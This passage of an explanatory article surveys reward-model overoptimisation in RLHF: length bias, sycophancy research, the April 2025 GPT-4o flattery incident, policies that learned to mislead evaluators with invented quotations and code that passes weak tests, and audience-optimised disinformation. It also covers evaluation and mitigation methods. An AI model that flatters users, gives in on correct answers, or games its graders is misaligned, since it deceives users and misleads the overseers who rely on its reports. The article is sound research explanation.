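The researchers calculated the last column by grouping answers into 20-token length ranges and measuring how much the average reward rose within each range. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within ranges, or about 2% of the overall rise. That percentage is rough because few answers from the trained policy were as short as those from the starting one. A run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, gave 15%. The Stack Exchange policy's answers were already close to the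 length limit at the start, so lengthening them could raise the reward less.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. They preferred the policies trained on the real reward models 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

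Any preference the judges have for long answers can explain at most part of this result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave longer answers than the length formula did, but these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty also made answers longer and less successful on those two datasets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length by adding description. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful to readers.

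Much of the length bias seems to come from the reward model rather than the raters. Adding training pairs that compared an answer to the question with an answer to a different question cut the reward's correlation with length on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35. Accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%, so the model did not need the stronger correlation to predict the raters' choices. The original models had low confidence on most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. They may have learned to rely on length from a few easy examples.

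*Aligning to Illusions* found that reward scores followed length more closely when the labels carried no information, so the raters' taste can't have caused the closer link. Policies can also exploit features other than length, since Rafailov and colleagues' length penalty did not prevent the decline in quality.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants also analysed famous poems as the work of whichever poet the user named, even though they could identify the real author when asked.

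To find out whether raters encourage this, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A simple statistical model that predicted the raters' choices from those features was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of the raters' choices. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

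A more direct test of raters and Claude 2's reward model used 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and then a sycophantic answer agreed persuasively while another answer corrected the user and explained why. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model also usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

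The reward model favoured the sycophantic answer 95% of the time when the alternative was a correction without an explanation. The sycophantic answers were much more detailed, which may account for part of that preference. Each was also the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts according to a reward model, so the test shows how the reward model scores unusually persuasive falsehoods, not how often it misjudges ordinary answers.

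### Why optimisation had mixed effects

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 32, the policy became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what the user liked.

Sharma and colleagues also added a request for truthful answers to the dialogue before scoring answers with the same reward model. Best-of-n sampling with these scores consistently gave less sycophantic answers than sampling with the ordinary scores. The reward model could therefore detect more sycophancy than its ordinary scores penalised.

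*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives separate conditions for when weak and strong optimisation increase sycophancy. Weak optimisation increases it if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones when the user is wrong. Under best-of-n sampling with a large n, the effect depends on which answers are most common among the very highest scores. Weak and strong optimisation against the same reward model can therefore have opposite effects on sycophancy.

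Suppose 70% of a policy's answers correct the user and score 1, 27% agree clumsily and score 0, and 3% agree persuasively and score 2. Agreeing answers average only 0.2, so weak optimisation reduces them, but strong optimisation favours the persuasive ones because they score highest.

| n | Share of selected answers that agree with the user's mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 12% |
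| 8 | 22% |
| 32 | 62% |
| 100 | 95% |

A developer who tested this policy only up to n = 4 would conclude that the reward model eliminates sycophancy. Real reward models may behave differently. Sharma and colleagues also tested a policy instructed to be sycophantic, and best-of-n sampling reduced its sycophancy even at n = 4,096. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with 25% when a perfect judge of truth made the selection.

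### Where sycophancy begins

Sycophancy has sources other than human feedback. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) must have contributed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at successive stages of training. Every version with further training dropped some of its answers when a user objected, whereas models trained only to predict text seldom did.

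When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. This change arose after pretraining, but those later stages include supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the result does not by itself show that reward models caused it. Yao and colleagues also found a separate sycophantic behaviour with a different origin, so a remedy for one may not work on the other.

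Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that studies define sycophancy in five different ways and do not test how people perceive the answers. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be flattering the user or giving reasonable weight to new evidence. Tests with known correct answers partly avoid this problem because they can count only the changes from right to wrong.

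### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT exposed a very large number of users to sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had found such data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes involving memory and more recent data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The memory and data changes had each looked beneficial on their own.

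A small change in weights can reverse which answer scores higher under a combined reward. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data score it 2 points above. If the thumbs data have 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If they have 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI did not publish the reward weights it used or measure each change's contribution, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

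The company's tests missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its standard evaluations of behaviour looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Their reactions could not reveal a fault that users tend to reward.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not report sycophancy by name.

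OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first public explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who presses thumbs-up at the end of a pleasant exchange does not yet know whether the advice was good. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release.

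### Wrong answers that look right

A policy can also raise its ratings by making its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a policy based on Llama 2 read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a second policy wrote programs to solve coding problems.

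The researchers trained the question-answering policy in two separate runs, one using a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments and the other using one built from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, a pilot study had found that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's judgements.

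New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
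| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the outputs were hardly more correct. After training with the first reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The last column shows their false-positive rate on only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of its mistakes can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more.

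The question-answering policy learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and with quotations it had invented or chosen selectively. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the earlier program passed 58.3%, but only the earlier program failed the evaluators' own tests.

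When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and misled people far less when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, though those rewards may not have been typical of real training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim, so the figures in the table are uncertain. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in deployed systems.

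The programming result also provides less evidence about raters than the other two results, because a policy that passes two easy tests has exploited a weak grader. People who rely on similar tests then make the same error.

### Training for an audience's approval

Raters in the experiments so far were at least meant to judge quality, whereas customers and voters judge whether a message appeals to them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a Stanford University study, El and Zou (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over such audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay truthful.

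GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, each of whom chose between two messages. The researchers did not use a reward model. In the simpler method, they fine-tuned each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for harmful content. The table shows results for the method that used comments.

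| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Harm | Rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
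| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |

The study's best-known figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, is the change in the first row. It means that about 49 messages in 1,024 contained disinformation instead of 17, a larger rise than chance would explain. The rise in the last row is only about three messages, from 23 to 27 after rounding, and could easily be chance. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false, so approval and harm do not always rise together. As with sycophancy, training should increase a harm only where messages that contain it win more often.

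The paper's abstract overstates how closely some gains and harms went together. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric.

In two of the paper's examples, the trained model invented a small detail. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. In a third example, a campaign statement went from praising the candidate as a defender of the Constitution to accusing the "radical progressive left" of attacking it. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gain in appeal carried over from the simulated audience to people, at least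 for sales.

### Measuring what the scores reward

Studies of length or sycophancy start with a suspected bias. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, proposed a way to measure many features of a reward model at once. A language model first marks whether each answer has each of 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are what the developers want to reward, and the other 17 include eloquence and positive tone. A regression then estimates how much each feature adds to the score when the others stay the same:

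score = a constant for the prompt + the sum of the imprints of all features present + a remainder.

A feature's imprint is the number of reward points it is worth. Revel and colleagues compared a reward model from the OpenAssistant project before and after training on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale from roughly −8 to 6. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so training reduced the bias toward eloquence but did not remove it.

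The team also counted how often the reward model's scores contradicted the human labels, which they call alignment resistance.

| Change during training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | Language model agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | 26% | 74% |
| Right both times | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong both times | 18% | 34% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8% | 47% |

"Right" here means only that the score matches the label. After training, the scores still contradicted the labels on 26% of pairs, even though the reward model had trained on this dataset. Where the scores contradicted a label both times, the language model that marked the features usually contradicted it too. Either those labels were mistakes, or the two models shared a bias that the raters lacked.

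Many contradictions may be close calls, because the language model marked 73% of all pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness. Revel and colleagues checked some by hand and often could not tell the answers apart either. Other contradictions were reward model errors. When the team had another model rewrite a sample of answers in a different style without changing their meaning, agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only a change in positive tone had a clear effect. The imprints depend on the language model's marks, some of which changed when a different model assigned them.

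### Errors that better fitting can remove

A bias that comes from the reward model should shrink when the model predicts the same raters better. Length bias did shrink on WebGPT, where the extra training pairs halved the correlation between length and reward without reducing accuracy. On Stack Exchange, Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The policy's answers then averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated judges preferred them 57% of the time. But on RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62, so it does not work everywhere.

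Fitting a reward model more closely to human ratings does not help when the raters choose the wrong answer, such as a persuasive falsehood. Improvement then requires different judgements, for example from experts or from raters with more time or the means to check facts. Sharma and colleagues concluded that non-expert ratings alone may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy, because people chose less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

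Rater bias can also combine with a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. The model may learn a slight preference for confident writing from its raters and extend it to false answers that no rater saw. Retraining on new comparisons of those answers would correct their scores only if raters recognised them as false.

### Disagreement that is not error

Some labels conflict with the majority because raters want different things, not because they made mistakes. Suppose 60% of users want brief answers, 40% want detailed ones, and everyone labels according to their own taste. A reward model that gives each answer a single score has to treat the minority's 40% of labels as noise. Strong optimisation then gives nearly everyone brief answers, even though a policy that asked users what they wanted could satisfy both groups.

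Experiments on label noise usually do not separate labelling mistakes from real disagreement. Coste and colleagues imitated human disagreement by flipping labels, which makes those labels wrong by construction, although a rater who disagrees with the majority may not be wrong. SEAL likewise treats the human labels as correct when it calculates resistance, so a score that matches what most people prefer counts against the reward model whenever the individual rater preferred something else.

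Showing raters the same pair twice can help to distinguish error from preference. A rater who changes their answer was probably careless or undecided, whereas two raters who disagree and each repeat their choice probably want different things. Discussion also helps. It settled most disagreements among the researchers in the Reddit summarisation project, which suggests that these came from oversights or unclear criteria. On political or moral questions, people may still disagree after a long discussion, and a developer could not then use more accurate labels to decide which answer to reward.

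## Predicting and limiting the decline

Developers could avoid paying for failed training runs if they could predict which reward models will stay reliable under optimisation. They usually test a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often it scores the better answer higher. This accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well and those of reinforcement learning less well. Developers can also limit the decline in several ways, each of which works on only some kinds of error.

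### Accuracy before optimisation and quality after it

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench, the most widely used public test of reward models. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user requests that earlier tests had not used. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

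Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's test score and its average result across the tasks was 0.87. But best-of-16 is light optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats, and quality is usually still rising at that point. The test therefore predicts which reward models improve answers most at first, and these may not be the ones that best withstand heavy optimisation.

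The test predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. The team ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Weak reward models gave poor results, but those with test scores anywhere from 50 to 68 all raised the policy's average to about 60, the level that DPO reached with the same preference data. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had started from different models, even if both derived from the same Llama 3.1 base. In those cases, some of the reward models with the highest test scores hardly improved the policy. The team reported only the best checkpoint of each run, so its results leave out any later decline.

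Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used label noise to test how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, then calculated the first policy's improvement as a share of the second's. The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

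Which test pairs were most informative depended on how hard the policy was optimised. The best predictor for best-of-n sampling was accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones, while for PPO it was accuracy at telling the best answers from middling ones. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further towards the top answers, so errors in judging those answers matter more.

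These studies measured success with automatic tests or a gold model, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human voters. They chose nine highly rated reward models, used each to label answers for DPO training of the same eight-billion-parameter Llama policy, and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. Of the many measures in their test suite, Preference Proxy Evaluations, plain accuracy on a separate set of human comparisons best predicted the votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

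Judging each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. But with only nine reward models, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.77 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The result also may not carry over to PPO, because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers.

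### Score gaps and the speed of learning

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If a policy gives a good answer and a bad one equally often, each step of the simplest training method moves the odds towards the good answer in proportion to the score gap. A reward model with a gap of 0.8 therefore moves the policy 40 times as fast as one with a gap of 0.02, although both rank the answers correctly.

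Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's current answers to a prompt. The time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the average variance is 1,000 times smaller, this bound is therefore ten times as large, however accurate the reward model is.

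To test the theory, the researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of data: comparisons between the policy's own answers, and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order. They put all six models on a common scale.

| Share of training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
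|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold model with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of reinforcement learning, the rise in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

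The negative correlations don't mean accuracy is harmful. The experiment included a perfectly accurate reward model designed to produce slow learning, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers fell together, so we can't tell from those five which mattered more.

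High reward variance speeds up learning even when the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's score the most for every policy, but the model was inaccurate, so the gold score did not rise as much. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because the gold score can level off or fall once the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Reward variance is easy to check because it requires sampled answers but no human labels. It must be remeasured for each new policy, and the best reward model differed between policies.

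### Tests designed to predict overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured the gap between score and quality directly. They ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 1,024 on maths problems, with the share of correct answers as true quality, and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both the proxy score and true quality. They then calculated

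γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-quality curve.

A γ of zero means the two curves coincide. In the earlier invented example, true quality follows d(1 − 0.25d). If the proxy score rises in a straight line with slope 1, γ is 0.68. Halving the 0.25 coefficient to 0.125 reduces γ to 0.25.

Among 14 public reward models, γ was closely related to performance after both best-of-64 sampling and PPO. But measuring γ for one reward model requires scoring over half a million answers, 1,024 for each of 500 problems. Kim and colleagues looked for a smaller test that would give nearly the same information. They compared 16 test designs by r², the share of the variation in γ that each explains. The table shows five of these designs for one policy.

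| Correct answers per problem | Wrong answers per problem | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
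| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first design, which RewardBench uses for maths, was nearly useless here. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass by favouring short answers. The best design counts a problem as passed only if every correct answer scores above every wrong one. Taking answers from many models also helped, because it makes the test answers as varied as those a reward model scores in use.

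Other studies favour testing several answers per prompt. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* found that scores on a test comparing one correct solution with many wrong ones correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. According to a presentation of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, a developer with a fixed budget learns more by adding answers to each prompt than by adding prompts.

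The design that tracked γ most closely was not the best predictor of results after PPO. One design had an r² of almost 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO performance, while another had over 0.83 with PPO performance. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law and recommend using γ as a tool rather than a goal. With 14 reward models, though, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

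### Ensembles and the errors their members share

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a common way to account for a reward model's uncertainty. Coste and colleagues tested two cautious rules for combining the scores, which penalise disagreement differently. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. The table compares this reduction with a penalty of half the variance.

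| Standard deviation between members | Average reduction from taking the lowest score | Reduction from subtracting half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

The variance penalty barely lowers an answer's score when ensemble members disagree slightly, but lowers it heavily when they disagree a lot. Taking the lowest score needs no tuning, but a single member that wrongly gives a good answer a low score can rule it out. Both rules penalise unfamiliar answers, including good ones. Ensembles may also help reinforcement learning in another way, since Razin and colleagues point out that combining several reward models reduces the chance that all likely answers get nearly the same score.

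No way of combining scores can remove an error that every member makes. Suppose each member's error has variance 1, of which a share ρ is common to all members. The error of the mean of m members then has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m.

If half the error variance is shared by all ensemble members, averaging five members reduces the variance from 1 to 0.6, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505. With five members, the shared part makes up 83% of the remaining variance, and the cautious rules can't detect it either.

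Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that reward models in an ensemble share errors. Shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same labels and start from the same pretrained network. Using different data or pretrained networks should make the errors more varied, but a preference common to all the raters would remain in the labels.

### Stopping early

The simplest way to avoid the decline is to stop optimising before it begins. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early, so with either method the developer has to know where quality peaks. Finding that point requires a measure of quality that is not used in training.

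Malik and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best task scores from each PPO run, which is in effect early stopping. This is practical when answers are easy to mark, as in maths. For open-ended writing, checkpoints are usually scored with additional human ratings, which are expensive and contain the raters' own errors.

The policy's internal activations might give a warning that is easier to get. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. It also finds clear differences between a policy's internal activations for eight overoptimised answers and eight normal ones. Sixteen examples are too few to show how often such a warning would be wrong, and someone first has to recognise which answers are overoptimised.

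### Why a chi-squared limit bounds more damage

A KL limit lets a policy make a few very rare answers much more common, and Kwa and colleagues' theorem for heavy-tailed error relies on this. Both Huang and colleagues (2025) and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan have proposed chi-squared penalties, which restrict such increases more tightly.

Let w = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) be the factor by which optimisation has changed an answer's probability. The chi-squared divergence is

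χ² = the average of (w − 1)², over answers from the starting policy.

KL depends on the logarithm of w, whereas chi-squared depends on its square, so an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely counts for far more. This gives a direct bound on the damage. Write X for the reward model's error and s for its standard deviation under the starting policy. Optimisation raises the average error by the average of (w − 1)X, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this:

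rise in average error ≤ s × √χ².

The bound holds for any error distribution with finite variance, including heavy-tailed ones and those where the error depends on quality. There is no such bound for KL. The table shows the largest rise in average error for three reward models under a KL limit of 1 nat and under a chi-squared limit of 1. Each model overrates one kind of answer, and all three have an error standard deviation of 0.12.

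| Frequency of the overrated answer at the start | Amount by which it is overrated | Largest rise with KL at most 1 | Largest rise with χ² at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| 1 in a million | 120 | 11 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,200 | 81 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the KL limit allows a policy to give the overrated answer 6.8% of the time, while the chi-squared limit allows only 0.01%.

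The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Under a penalty of β × χ², the factor grows linearly, by 1/(2β) per point, and is zero for answers that score too low. At β = 0.05, a score advantage of 0.5 adds at most 5 to the factor under the chi-squared penalty but multiplies it by about 22,000 under the KL penalty. The same β does not make the two penalties equally strong, but a single extreme score has much less influence under chi-squared.

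The disadvantage is that a chi-squared limit also restricts useful optimisation. If scores never tie, best-of-n sampling has

χ² = (n − 1)² / (2n − 1),

which is about n/2 for large n. Best-of-1,000 therefore has a chi-squared of 499, and the bound allows average error to rise by 22 standard deviations. With normal errors, the rise can't exceed about 3.2. A developer who chooses a limit to guard against the worst case would therefore stop too early if the errors were in fact normal.

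Subtracting the largest possible error from the average score gives a guaranteed minimum for true quality. Pessimistic methods maximise such a minimum instead of the best estimate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* credits these methods and robust ensembles with reducing overoptimisation. It also cites a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting scores can fail while one trained on pessimistic scores succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

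The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of s. In the last row of the table, a developer who checked 30,000 answers would almost certainly miss the overrated one and conclude that the reward model had no error. Chi-squared limits the effect of rare errors, but the developer can't tell from such a sample how large that effect may be.

### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

As the policy's answers move away from the reward model's training data, developers can collect new comparisons of its current answers, train a new reward model on those comparisons and continue optimising.

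Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k rounds of equal length, with a new reward model for each. One round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

gold score = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Relabelling therefore raises the gold score by b·d·log k compared with a single round of the same total distance. With the earlier invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, one round ending at a KL of 20 reaches a gold score of 1.8, while two rounds would reach 3.0 and four 4.3. The benefit comes entirely from reducing the falling term, so relabelling mainly addresses errors on unfamiliar answers. It leaves *a* unchanged and does not reduce the effect of random error within the training range.

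The prediction assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, so the tenth round offers as much room for improvement as the first. It also assumes that distances add up, so two rounds with a KL of 5 each end at a KL of 20 from the original policy. Even if both assumptions hold at first, the formula must eventually fail, because log k has no upper limit and the predicted quality would grow without end. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when each round covers too short a distance, and they left testing the assumptions to later work.

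Razin and colleagues' experiment supports part of the reasoning, although it had only one round of labelling. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's answers raised the gold score slowly and tended to cause reward hacking. A gold model provided the labels, so the experiment did not test whether people can judge the policy's answers reliably.

Each round also needs enough labels. Gao and colleagues found that a reward model needs at least about 2,000 comparisons. If each reward model learned only from its own round, the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit dataset would support at most 32 rounds, and each reward model would be barely useful. Keeping the old comparisons and adding new ones avoids this problem, but the old ones become less and less informative about the current policy.

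*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes adapting the reward model during training without new human labels. The reward model uses the policy's internal activations as input, so it can change as the policy changes. This would make it harder for the policy to exploit one fixed pattern, such as apologising. But the activations contain no new human judgements, so the method is unlikely to correct errors in what the reward model has learned about people's preferences.

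### Training on exploited outputs

Instead of waiting for a policy to find a reward model's errors, developers can search for them deliberately. This is called adversarial training, and it has four steps:

1. Search for answers that the reward model scores highly, using best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning or another model.
2. Have a more reliable judge pick out those that are actually bad.
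3. Add comparisons in which an ordinary good answer beats each bad one.
4. Retrain the reward model and repeat the search.

This addresses errors that are too rare to appear in an ordinary dataset. The earlier reward model overrates one summary in 10,000, so best-of-1,000 sampling returns a flawed summary about 10% of the time. If retraining corrects that flaw and the next one affects one summary in 100,000, the rate falls to about 1%, but best-of-10,000 sampling raises it to about 10% again. Removing the most common flaws therefore delays the decline, but a search much stronger than the one used in training can still find the others. Retraining may also create new errors. For example, the reward model may learn to mark down every apology because many of the answers that exploited it contained one.

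A milder method makes the reward model less sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs of reward models to test their robustness, and trained models to withstand such changes. When they used these models to improve a policy's outputs, the outputs won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with a standard reward model. Even this best result is a modest gain over the 50% expected if the two were equally good. The training also helps only with changes that the designers know should leave quality the same.

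### Removing a known bias

If developers know that a reward model overrates some feature, they can correct the score directly. For length, the simplest correction is

corrected score = score − c × length.

Choosing c is difficult because a natural choice, the value that removes all correlation between score and length, can also remove useful information. In the earlier example, length is the sum of informativeness and wordiness. Suppose that quality is informativeness alone, and that a biased reward model's score is informativeness plus length.

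| Correction c | Remaining correlation with length | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.71 |

The ideal correction leaves a correlation of 0.71 between score and length, because informative answers are longer. Removing the correlation completely makes the score a worse guide to quality than leaving it uncorrected. Finding the ideal c requires evidence beyond the scores and lengths, such as ratings of answers with the same content at different lengths.

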